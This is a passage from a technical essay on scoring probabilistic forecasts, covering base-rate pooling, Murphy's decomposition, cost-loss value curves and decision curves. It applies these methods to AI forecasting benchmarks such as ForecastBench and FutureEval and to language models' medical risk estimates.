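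$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64$$

The pooled forecasts are perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.16 and an AUC of 0.90, but the forecaster can't distinguish between any two claims on the same topic.

### Skill on two islands without forecasts

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two small islands where forecasters can do no better than draw temperatures at random from each island's own climate. For each of 40,000 simulated days on each island, they drew 100 temperatures this way and used the share above zero as the forecast probability that the day would be above zero. When the two climates were the same, the skill score was zero. It rose as they moved the average temperatures apart, although the forecasts still contained no information about the day's weather. With averages one standard deviation above and below zero, the chance of a day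 above zero is 84% on one island and 16% on the other, which gives a skill score of about 0.46 when the islands are pooled.

Real forecasts show the same effect. Hamill and Juras calculated Gilbert's score, on which Finley's tornado forecasts got 0.216, for 25 winters of American rainfall forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they averaged the scores of six groups, each made up of places with similar base rates.

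Pooling can also make a clear advantage look small. If a second forecaster has a skill of 0.20 within both of the topics above, its pooled score is 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the first forecaster.

Whether the pooled skill is false depends on what the reader already knows, because the base rate stands for what a reader could know without the forecaster. Someone who has never heard of either topic learns a lot from being told that claims on one of them usually fail, while someone who already knows the two rates learns nothing. If we use a single rate for a test that mixes elections, football and share prices, we assume that the reader knows very little about any of them.

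The wording of questions can have the same effect. Take 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true, and reverse half of them at random, so that "the bill will pass" becomes "the bill will not pass". A forecaster who states 30% for each original claim and 70% for each reversed one still scores 0.21. But about half the claims are now true, so the reference score is 0.25 and the skill rises from 0 to 0.16.

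### Scoring each topic separately

Hamill and Juras recommend stratifying, which means dividing the forecasts into groups with similar base rates and scoring each group separately. An analyst who still wants a single number can calculate it in two ways, both of which give the islanders a skill of zero. The first is to use each group's own base rate as the reference but add up the errors across groups before dividing. The second is to calculate a skill score for each group and average the scores.

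The options differ when some groups are harder to predict than others. *Exploring ensemble forecast calibration issues using reforecast data sets*, a set of slides, gives an example with two places where the forecast chance of heavy rain was 5% and none fell. The skill was 0 at the place where the climatological chance was also 5%, and 0.96 at the place where it was 25%. Averaging the two skills gives 0.48, while adding up the errors before calculating the skill gives 0.92, because the second place supplies nearly all of the reference error.

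The average is closer to what most people would expect "overall skill" to mean, but Hamill and Juras warn that outliers may distort it. Small groups also make the reference too strong, because a base rate calculated from the same outcomes fits them too well. With $n$ questions in a group, the expected reference score is $1 - 1/n$ times what it should be, which makes it about 7% too low for a topic with 14 questions. Base rates from older data avoid this problem. Hamill and Juras also suggest scoring the base-rate forecasts themselves to see whether they get zero, a simple check that would work for any benchmark.

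*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) examines a four-year forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency. The contest had hundreds of questions on subjects from elections to epidemics, each with two to five possible answers. Competitors updated their forecasts daily until a question closed. If every daily forecast counted equally, a question open for 100 days would count 20 times as much as one open for five. The contest therefore averaged the daily scores within each question, then across questions.

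Merkle and Hartman show that Murphy's identity still holds for such weighted scores. With $J$ questions, each daily forecast on question $j$, which is open for $n_j$ days, gets the weight $1/(J n_j)$. A group's share $w_k$ is the sum of its forecasts' weights, and its observed frequency is the weighted average of their outcomes.

Merkle and Hartman also deal with arbitrary labels. The base rate of "answer A" means little when A is a candidate on one question and a range of share prices on the next, and relabelling the answers changes both reliability error and resolution. They therefore order the answers at random many times and average the results. This removes the effect of arbitrary labels but not the pooling problem. On yes/no questions, the random labels bring the base rate to about 50%, so a forecaster still gets credit for knowing that most dramatic events don't happen.

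### When the base rate is the model's own accuracy

For answer confidence, each model brings its own base rate. Compare a model that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% with one that is right half the time but has a good idea of when:

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Uncertainty term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 |
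| 89% for half the answers, 11% for the rest | 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets less than half the Brier score of the second.

The Brier score still favours the model most people should use. Someone who accepts only the second model's 89% answers gets half as many answers as from the first model, and those answers are less often right. The ranking is misleading only if it is read as a measure of how well each model rates its own answers. To measure that, a benchmark needs to report accuracy alongside a skill score that uses each model's accuracy as the reference. It could also have both models rate the same set of answers, which gives them a common base rate, but at least one model would then be rating answers it did not produce.

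Very accurate models are also harder to test. On 200 questions, a model that is right 95% of the time makes about ten mistakes, so any estimate of how well its confidence picks out mistakes depends on those ten.

### Three thousand Polymarket questions

Li and colleagues' test of Claude and Qwen models on Polymarket questions shows how much the choice of questions matters for event forecasts. The questions cover nine topics and come from more than 600,000 settled markets. On the later half of the questions, the four Claude models beat the base rate's Brier score by 0.024 to 0.033. The larger Qwen model beat it by 0.006, which was too small a gain to distinguish from zero.

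Newer Claude versions did no better. On questions that both versions answered, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, which may be chance, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, which probably isn't. The differences between topics were much larger. These are the Brier scores for the four topics with more than 100 questions:

| Topic | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Smaller Qwen |
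|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.203 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.248 |

Li and colleagues give no base rates for the topics, so the scores don't show that Claude is good at weather and poor at sports. If 15% of the weather questions ended in "yes", always saying 15% would score 0.1275, about the same as the three Claude models in the table. If half did, the models' scores would be excellent. Comparisons along a row are safer, because the models answered the same questions.

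The overall gain has a similar weakness, because it is measured against a single base rate of roughly 32% for all topics. Suppose half the questions had a base rate of 15% and the other half had 49%. A forecaster who knew only which half a question belonged to would gain 0.029, as much as a typical Claude model. The real topics may differ less, but some of the gain probably comes from recognising the type of question.

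The appendix gives Murphy's three parts for "Opus", a model whose version it doesn't specify. The model's resolution on the later questions was about 16% of the uncertainty term. Resolution appears to have fallen from the earlier questions, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.040 to 0.061 for the earlier questions, 0.027 to 0.045 for the later ones), so the fall is uncertain.

Similar scores from four Claude models are also weaker evidence than similar scores from four unrelated forecasters would be. The models' squared errors on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.75, so they mostly went wrong on the same questions.

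The study uses old models without search. It also doesn't compare their forecasts with market prices or human forecasts, so it can't show how much better a forecast on these questions could have been.

### Remembered outcomes and missing answers

When a test uses questions that have already settled, a model's training data may include the outcomes. If a model has memorized a share $r$ of the outcomes and states the base rate for the rest, its skill score is $r$. Memorizing 11% to 15% of the outcomes would therefore explain the Claude models' whole advantage over the base rate.

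Li and colleagues treated questions that settled on or after 30 June 2025 as new to all four Claude models. But they list January 2026 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, and only 664 of the 1,152 such questions it answered settled after that month. Its score on the 1,152 questions may therefore partly reflect outcomes it saw in training rather than prediction.

There is little sign that remembering outcomes helped the models. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions both answered. Measured against the base rate, three of the four Claude models also did no better on questions from 2024 and earlier, which they had the best chance of remembering, than on later questions. The clearest hint of memory is that all four models did better on the most heavily traded third of the questions than on the least traded third in the earlier period, but worse in the later period. One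 would expect this if models remember prominent outcomes, though heavily traded questions may also have had different base rates in the two periods.

The surest protection is to ask before anyone knows the answer, which makes a test slow but rules out remembered outcomes.

Missing answers cause a different distortion. Suppose half the questions in a test are toss-ups and half have a 5% chance of "yes". An honest forecaster who answers them all expects a Brier score of about 0.15. A forecaster with the same knowledge who skips the toss-ups expects 0.0475. Skipping also affects answer confidence, because a model that declines hard questions raises its accuracy.

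In Li and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 gave no readable probability for 706 of the 3,000 questions (24%). They compared pairs of models only on questions both had answered, and point out that replacing missing probabilities with any fixed number would bias the comparison. Merkle and Hartman's decomposition can't directly handle missing forecasts.

Live contests use cruder rules to discourage skipping questions. Metaculus ranks the bots in its FutureEval tournaments by the sum of their scores, so a bot's rank depends on how many questions it answers as well as on its skill. In spring 2026, FutureSearch's bot had an average score good enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of 297 questions. With so few answers, though, its high average could also have been luck.

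### ForecastBench and the 2024 superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half, called "dataset questions", come from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics.

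Its main score since March 2026 is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier}}\right) \times 100\%$$

A higher index is better. A perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always says 50% scores 50%. The index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right, and it doesn't correct for the base rate. If 2% of claims are true, a forecaster who always says 2% scores 86%.

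The index is not strictly proper, as a reader pointed out in a comment. Kučinskas and colleagues say that it is, because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but for a single question the index is one minus the absolute error, which rewards a forecaster for saying 0% or 100%. The problem shrinks quickly as questions are added. With 100 unrelated claims that the forecaster thinks are each 70% likely, the best probability to report for each is about 70.2%.

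The harder problem is that the people and the machines answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while AI systems keep receiving new questions. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's published code to explain how it adjusts for difficulty on market questions:

1. Take the forecaster's squared error on each question and subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due.
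2. Average these differences. A negative average means that the forecaster beat the market.
3. Add the market's average Brier score across the whole pool of questions, and convert the sum to a Brier Index.

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had settled by August 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. Adding the pool's average of 0.0769 to that difference gives 0.0596, or an index of 75.6%.

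The third step makes the index drift. In April the superforecasters had an index of 80.3% on market questions. It fell by 4.7 points in four months because the pool now contained harder questions, although their forecasts and their lead over the market stayed the same. Indexes from different months therefore can't be compared.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above them on market questions. A few months earlier, Kučinskas and colleagues had extrapolated past progress and expected parity around May 2027.

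A test of whether Cassi's system differed from the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. A difference of the observed size would be common if the two were equally good, but also if one were slightly better, so "indistinguishable" here does not mean "equal". The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. In April, it objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison was partly an extrapolation, that developers now knew what the dataset questions were like, and that the superforecasters had worked under time pressure and without teams. It also said that some models copied the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. After the July announcement, the company repeated in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts were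 two years old and complained that the institute still hadn't dealt with copying.

The institute had already conceded part of this. It listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats, said that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The institute itself had also published the finding about GPT-4.5.

Dominus's analysis answers much of the complaint about copying. Because the score subtracts the market's error, a forecaster who copies the price gets no credit for it. In August, submitting the ten-day-old price shown in the prompt would have given an index of 70.9%, and copying the price on the due date would have given 72.3%. Cassi's system scored 76.6%, so copying alone can't explain its result.

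Of 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than copying the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (0.002 to 0.035). Dominus considers the uncorrected results fair because other people had already singled out these two. This reasoning is doubtful for Cassi's system, since the institute singled it out for leading the same table. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters is far smaller than the uncertainty about either result.

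Ordinary models also forecast market questions much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its baseline models with and without it. On these questions, their typical index was 68.1% with the price and 51.5% without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%.

### FutureEval's shared questions

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. It also chooses the bot team by its results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection.

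In spring 2026 the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.9. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. Metaculus warns against calling this a tie, because 99 questions are too few to show that the true difference is zero. The same caution applies to the summer result of 0.26 points, for which Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. The bots' improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is much clearer, because the intervals for that quarter and spring 2026 are far apart.

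In summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Averaging forecasts helps a team only when its members are good forecasters. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

These contests mostly measure specialised systems that search for news, run several models and combine the results. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these systems. A percentage that a chatbot gives in passing, without research, may be much worse than a forecast from either.

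Neither the Brier Index nor a head-to-head score shows whether a lead, such as Cassi's over the market, comes from better resolution or better calibration. All these questions are about events in the world, so a high rank doesn't show whether a model can predict which of its own answers are wrong.

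## The value of a forecast to users with different costs

Forecasts with a single Brier score can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. A 10% chance of frost may be enough for a fruit grower to act, while an office worker can ignore it. Meteorologists study such differences with a simple decision model, which Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström.

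### Protect or take the risk

An event would cause a user a loss $L$. The user can prevent the loss by taking precautions, which cost $C$ whether or not the event happens.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| User protects | $C$ | $C$ |
| User doesn't protect | $L$ | 0 |

If the event has probability $p$, a user who takes no precautions loses $pL$ on average. Protecting costs $C$ for certain, so it is cheaper when $C < pL$. The user should therefore act when

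$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

The cost-loss ratio is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If heating an orchard for a night costs $1,000 and frost would destroy fruit worth $20,000, the ratio is 0.05, and the grower should light the heaters whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

The rule also works for answer confidence, where the event is a wrong answer and the precaution is checking the answer. If checking takes five minutes and relying on a wrong answer wastes an hour, the ratio is 5/60. The user should then check every answer with a confidence below about 92%.

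To find out what a forecast is worth, one compares three average expenses over many occasions. Let $o$ be the base rate.

- Someone who knows only the base rate either always protects, at a cost of $C$ each time, or never does, and loses $oL$ on average. They choose the cheaper habit, so $E_{\text{base}} = \min(C, oL)$.
- Someone with perfect knowledge protects only when the event is coming, so $E_{\text{perfect}} = oC$.
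- Someone who uses a forecast pays $C$ whenever they protect and $L$ for every event that catches them unprotected. If they protect on a share $s$ of occasions and are caught out on a share $m$, then $E_{\text{forecast}} = sC + mL$.

Relative value is the saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from perfect knowledge:

$$V = \frac{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

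A perfect forecast has a value of 1, a forecast no better than the base rate has a value of 0, and one that leaves the user worse off has a negative value.

Suppose that, in the period of Finley's forecasts, every tornado cost an unprepared district $1,000, and precautions that prevented this loss cost $100. Over the 2,803 occasions, districts that never took precautions would have lost $51,000, and perfect knowledge would have cut this to $5,100. Districts that followed Finley would have paid for precautions 100 times and suffered 23 unexpected tornadoes, for a total of $33,000. His forecasts would therefore have saved $18,000 of a possible $45,900, which gives them a value of 0.39. Gilbert's imaginary forecaster, who always ruled out tornadoes, had a higher success rate than Finley, but those forecasts had a value of zero.

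### Value curves

A value curve plots relative value against the cost-loss ratio. For any yes/no forecast with some skill, it peaks where the ratio equals the base rate. To see why, write $\alpha$ for $C/L$ and divide all the expenses by $L$. When $\alpha$ is below the base rate, always protecting is the cheaper habit, so

$$V = \frac{\alpha - s\alpha - m}{\alpha - o\alpha} = \frac{1-s}{1-o} - \frac{m}{\alpha(1-o)}$$

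When a user's cost-loss ratio $\alpha$ is below the base rate, always protecting is cheaper than never protecting, and the value of a forecast rises with $\alpha$. Above the base rate, never protecting is cheaper, and the value falls as false alarms get more expensive. The value is highest when $\alpha$ equals the base rate, because both options then cost the same and the base rate doesn't help the user choose between them.

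Richardson notes that the peak value equals the share of events that the forecaster warned of minus the share of non-events with a false alarm. Peirce proposed the same score in 1884, so Finley's 0.523 was also the value of his forecasts to someone with a cost-loss ratio of 1.8%. The curve reaches zero at ratios of 0.85%, the share of Finley's all-clears that were followed by tornadoes, and 28%, the share of his warnings that were. Anyone with a ratio below 0.85% should have protected all the time, and anyone with a ratio above 28% should have ignored the warnings.

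Richardson's main example is a single computer forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. It covers the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, while those with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value. Probabilities from a set of simulations were worth more to everyone and helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold. Warning everyone when the probability of rain reached 20% would suit users with low ratios but harm those with high ones.

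AI weather models show the same advantage. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), a single next-day forecast had value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while a set of forecasts had value from 0.01 to 0.89.

Real users tend to have low cost-loss ratios. Richardson lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Forecasts of rare events can therefore be useful even when their skill scores are low. For rain above 20 mm, which fell on about 2% of occasions, the forecasts had a skill score of only 0.06 but a peak value of about 0.6. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) describes a similar case for electricity companies that send out repair crews before storms. Value peaked at a ratio of 0.022, close to the frequency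 of the outages. The peak value was 0.377 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.302 for forecasts five days ahead.

Many published curves, however, overstate the value of a forecast because they assume that each user acts at whichever threshold turned out to work best. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) calls this potential value, as distinct from realised value. The curves for *MW-Nowcast*, a Microsoft rain model (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), also show potential value. The model kept substantial value four to six hours ahead, when its rivals had little. A real user has to choose a threshold from past forecasts, and CAWCR's *Cost/loss model and the relative value* notes that the actual value may then be lower if conditions change or the past sample was too small.

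A user who has no record of how a forecaster's past probabilities turned out can only compare the stated probability with their own cost-loss ratio. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2018) calls this taking the forecast at face value. Most people who read a percentage from a chatbot have to do this.

### Models A and B at face value

Models A and B judged the same 1,000 claims, 30% of them true. A used only 20% and 40% and was perfectly calibrated, while B used 5% and 90% for claims that came true 10% and 60% of the time. Suppose that each true claim is an event worth protecting against and that $L = 1$. Three users who take the numbers at face value would fare like this:

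| Cost-loss ratio | Expense with base rate | Expense with A | Expense with B | Value of A | Value of B | Value of B, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.092 | 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.340 | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |

At a ratio of 0.3, both models identify some claims as worth protecting against and others as not, and B sorts them better. The user of A protects 500 times and misses 100 events, for a total of 0.3 × 500 + 100 = 250. The user of B protects 400 times and misses 60 events, for a total of 180.

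When protection costs 0.08, A's user protects every time, because A's probabilities of 20% and 40% are both above the threshold. The user would do the same knowing only the base rate, so A's forecasts neither help nor hurt. B's user leaves the 5% claims unprotected. These come true 10% of the time, so each loses the user 0.10 on average, more than the 0.08 that protection would have cost. When protection costs 0.7, B's user pays for it on claims to which B assigns 90%, though only 60% of them come true.

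Relabelling B's numbers as 10% and 60% stops the harm to both of these users but gives them no benefit, because both groups of claims are on the same side of each user's threshold. The user at 0.3 gets the same value before and after. Resolution thus determines how much users could gain from a forecast, and reliability determines whether a user who trusts the numbers will get that gain.

A's forecasts have value only for ratios between 0.2 and 0.4. B's have value between 0.1 and 0.6, but they leave users worse off between 0.05 and 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.9. At a ratio just below 0.9, a user of B's forecasts pays 0.42 instead of 0.30, and the value is close to −4.

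*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that following a forecast beats never acting if events given probabilities above the user's threshold happen more often than the threshold, and beats always acting if events given probabilities below it happen less often. A calibrated forecast meets both conditions apart from chance, so on average it doesn't harm any user. A forecast can also meet them without being calibrated. It would make no difference to the user with a threshold of 0.3 if B's forecasts of 90% were 35% instead, because both are above the threshold.

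### The Brier score as an average over users

A forecaster who publishes a probability doesn't know every reader's costs. One way to handle this is to assume that users' cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that each user has a loss of $L = 1$, and that all users act as if the stated probability were correct.

For a single claim with stated probability $p$ and outcome $x$, users with a ratio $\alpha$ below $p$ protect and pay $\alpha$. The others, a share $1-p$ of them, don't protect and pay $x$. The average expense is

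$$\int_0^p \alpha\,d\alpha + (1-p)x = \frac{p^2}{2} + (1-p)x$$

If the claim is false, this is $p^2/2$. If it is true, it is $p^2/2 + 1 - p$, which equals $(1-p)^2/2 + 1/2$. Both cases fit the expression $(p-x)^2/2 + x/2$, so averaging over all claims gives

$$\text{average expense} = \frac{\text{Brier} + o}{2}$$

Someone who states the base rate every time has a Brier score of $o(1-o)$, and a perfect forecaster has a score of zero. The saving from the forecast as a share of the saving from perfect knowledge is therefore

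$$\frac{o(1-o) - \text{Brier}}{o(1-o)} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{o(1-o)}$$

which is the skill score. For models A and B, the average expenses are 0.250 and 0.244, compared with 0.255 for the base rate and 0.150 for perfect knowledge. B's skill of 0.11 means that this imaginary population would save 11% of what it could have saved.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) credits the result to a 1966 paper by Murphy and describes the skill score as the average of relative value over all cost-loss ratios. This description is imprecise, because it holds for the users' total savings but not for the average height of the value curve. B's curve has an average height of −0.18 because users with cost-loss ratios near 0.9 have little to gain even from a perfect forecast, and dividing their small losses by that small gain produces large negative values.

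The assumption that users' ratios are spread evenly is also hard to defend. If most users have ratios below 0.15, as in Richardson's examples, an even spread puts 85% of users at ratios that are rare in reality. The skill score is still a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the users, but someone who knows their own ratio will learn more from the forecast's value at that ratio.

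### Murphy diagrams

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, recommend plotting results for the whole range of cost-loss ratios $\theta$. At each ratio, they calculate how much more the user pays than someone with perfect knowledge would. With $L = 1$, this extra cost is $\theta$ for a false alarm and $1-\theta$ for a missed event, because the user who misses an event suffers the loss but saves the price of protection. They call the plot of the average extra cost against $\theta$ a Murphy diagram, though they trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. A lower curve is better, and the area under it is half the Brier score.

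Every proper score is a weighted average of the heights of this curve, and different scores' weights correspond to different populations of users. The Brier score gives all ratios equal weight, whereas the logarithmic score uses the weight $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 at a ratio of 0.5, about 10 at 0.11 and about 100 at 0.01. Model B beat A on the Brier score but lost on the logarithmic score because B is better for users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.6, and the logarithmic score gives extra weight to users outside that range.

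Delong and Wüthrich show that Murphy's three parts can also be calculated separately at every point of the curve. For B, miscalibration does harm only at ratios from 0.05 to 0.1 and from 0.6 to 0.9. The area between the original and relabelled curves in these ranges is 0.01875, exactly half of B's reliability error of 0.0375. About 96% of that area is in the upper range, so nearly all of B's reliability error falls on users for whom protection is expensive. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) includes a similar pair of curves, one for users who trust the numbers and one for users who have found the best threshold.

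When two forecasters' curves cross, which one is better depends on the user. Such crossings seem to be common. Ehm and colleagues compared ten artificial forecasters, designed to resemble members of the public who predicted world events, on 21 questions. Only three of the 45 possible pairs had one forecaster that was at least as good as the other at every ratio. One forecaster did best over a wide range of ratios, but four others each beat all the rest at some other ratios.

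Sometimes one forecast is better than another at every cost-loss ratio, so their value curves don't cross. Over 186 quarters of American economic history, professional forecasters gave better probabilities of a recession at every ratio than a statistical model based on interest rates. Their lead was clearly larger than chance would explain only at low ratios, and they had seen recent news that the model didn't use.

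### When one forecaster is better for everyone

If two forecasters are calibrated, one is at least as good as the other for every user exactly when its probabilities are a "mean-preserving spread" of the other's, a condition from the statistician David Blackwell. This means that you can produce its probabilities by splitting the other's groups into more extreme ones without changing the averages.

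The relabelled B passes this test against A. A's 500 claims at 20% can be split into 400 at 10% and 100 at 60%, which still average 20%. Its 500 claims at 40% can be split into 200 at 10% and 300 at 60%, which still average 40%. Together these make 600 claims at 10% and 400 at 60%, which is the relabelled B. This is Bröcker's test of sufficiency in the opposite direction, because in the earlier test a random relabelling of B's forecasts reproduced A's.

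Higher resolution doesn't guarantee more value for every user. Suppose model D gives 90% to one seventh of the claims and 20% to the rest, and is perfectly calibrated. It has the same base rate as the relabelled B, the same resolution of 0.06 and the same Brier score of 0.15. A user with a ratio of 0.7 gets a value of 0.32 from D and none from B, while a user with a ratio of 0.15 gets 0.29 from B and none from D. These users can't choose the right model from a score that depends only on reliability error and resolution.

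*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* applied Blackwell's test to the novices who learned to judge blood cells. It recalibrated their judgements from before and after the practice with the AI, then plotted the cumulative area under each distribution. The later judgements would count as more informative if their line was never below the earlier one and both ended at the same height. They met this condition by a small margin, which was about the same in the groups that had seen probabilities and the group that hadn't. The AI's line was far above all the novices' lines. These results support the earlier conclusion that the novices had learned to be less extreme rather than to recognise the cells.

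### Partial protection, risk and more than two choices

The cost-loss model assumes that precautions prevent the whole loss, but it is easily adapted to partial protection. If the event still causes a loss $R$ despite the precautions, the average cost of protecting is $C + pR$, so the user should act when $p > C/(L-R)$. Sandbags that cost $1,000 and prevent a $10,000 flood loss are worth laying when the chance of flooding is above 10%. If they only reduce the loss to $4,000, the threshold rises to about 17%.

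The model also assumes that users care only about their long-run average expense. A household that a flood would ruin may sensibly protect itself at a much lower probability than $C/L$. Richardson handles this by replacing money with utility, on a scale where no expense counts as 1 and the full loss as 0. The threshold is then one minus the utility of paying for protection. If the household rates paying for protection at 0.97, it should act once the probability of a flood reaches 3%. Richardson thinks most users are probably averse to risk, which would push real thresholds even lower. The formula for relative value stays the same in both cases, with the new ratio in place of $C/L$.

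Unknown costs are a bigger difficulty. The study of repair crews estimated that, under its central assumptions, a company could afford to pay $1,546 per county per day to have crews ready early. The figure was ten times as high if electricity was worth $5,000 per megawatt-hour and early crews restored it 50% faster. Hoessly warns that medical calculations of this kind become arbitrary if the threshold isn't tied to the real harms and benefits of the treatment. A value curve avoids part of the problem because users need to know only roughly where they are on it.

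Many decisions also have more than two options. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues consider a user who can choose how much protection to buy, such as the height of a flood barrier. If each extra centimetre costs $C$ and each centimetre of water above the barrier causes a loss of $L$, the best height is the one the water will exceed with probability $C/L$. This user needs probabilities for many water levels, so a single statement such as "20% chance of flooding" isn't enough, however well calibrated. Palmer and Richardson therefore prefer to summarise rain forecasts by averaging the skill score over many amounts of rain as well as over users. By this measure, the value of the European centre's forecasts doubled in the 15 years to 2014.

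### A value curve for Claude

There seem to be no published value curves for language models' event forecasts, but the KalshiBench table for Claude Opus 4.5 contains enough to calculate one. Suppose a user protects against "yes" whenever Claude's stated probability is above the user's cost-loss ratio. With $L = 1$, the total expenses over the 300 questions are:

| Cost-loss ratio | With base rate | With perfect knowledge | With Claude | Relative value |
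|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 12.1 | 33.4 | −0.19 |
| 0.2 | 60.0 | 24.2 | 59.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 90.0 | 36.3 | 84.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 120.0 | 48.4 | 101.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 121.0 | 60.5 | 111.5 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 121.0 | 72.6 | 115.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 121.0 | 84.7 | 125.0 | −0.11 |
| 0.8 | 121.0 | 96.8 | 124.8 | −0.16 |
| 0.9 | 121.0 | 108.9 | 125.0 | −0.33 |

The curve looks like model B's. It peaks at a ratio of 0.4, next to the base rate of 40.3%, and is negative towards both ends, where Claude was overconfident. Users with low or high ratios would have done better to ignore Claude's forecasts, but its overall skill score of about 0.06 on these questions doesn't show this.

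The ends of the curve depend on few events. At a ratio of 0.1, the harm comes from 7 "yes" outcomes among the 36 questions left unprotected, and if four fewer had resolved "yes", the forecasts would have helped. Recalibration would have removed the harm but added no value at ratios of 0.1 or of 0.7 and above, because no other threshold would have beaten the base rate there. Claude had no access to news, and a current model with search might have a much better curve.

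### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers use a version of the value curve called the decision curve. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. In the cost-loss model, the benefit is $L - C$ and the harm is $C$, so the threshold is again $C/L$.

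The decision curve plots net benefit at each threshold $t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Net benefit is the saving compared with treating nobody, divided by $L - C$. At any given threshold, forecasters therefore rank in the same order by net benefit as by relative value. Researchers plot net benefit across thresholds and compare the curve with the results of treating everyone and treating nobody.

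Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Artificial Neural Networks for Assessing 1-Year Mortality*, drew decision curves directly from probabilities that language models stated. They gave Qwen-2 7B and Llama-3 8B the discharge records of 2,758 heart attack patients and asked each model to estimate each patient's risk of dying within a year by choosing the closest number from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Within a year, 17.2% of the patients died. The researchers compared the language models with SWEDEHEART-AI, a small neural network designed for this task.

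The curves of both language models nearly coincided with the curve for treating everyone. At a threshold of 15%, treating everyone had a net benefit of 26.1 per 1,000 patients. Qwen-2 added 0.4, Llama-3 added 0.1 and the neural network SWEDEHEART-AI added 13.2. The relative value was less than 0.01 for each language model and 0.09 for the neural network. The language models probably added so little because they gave few patients a risk of 0 or 0.1, the only available numbers below the threshold.

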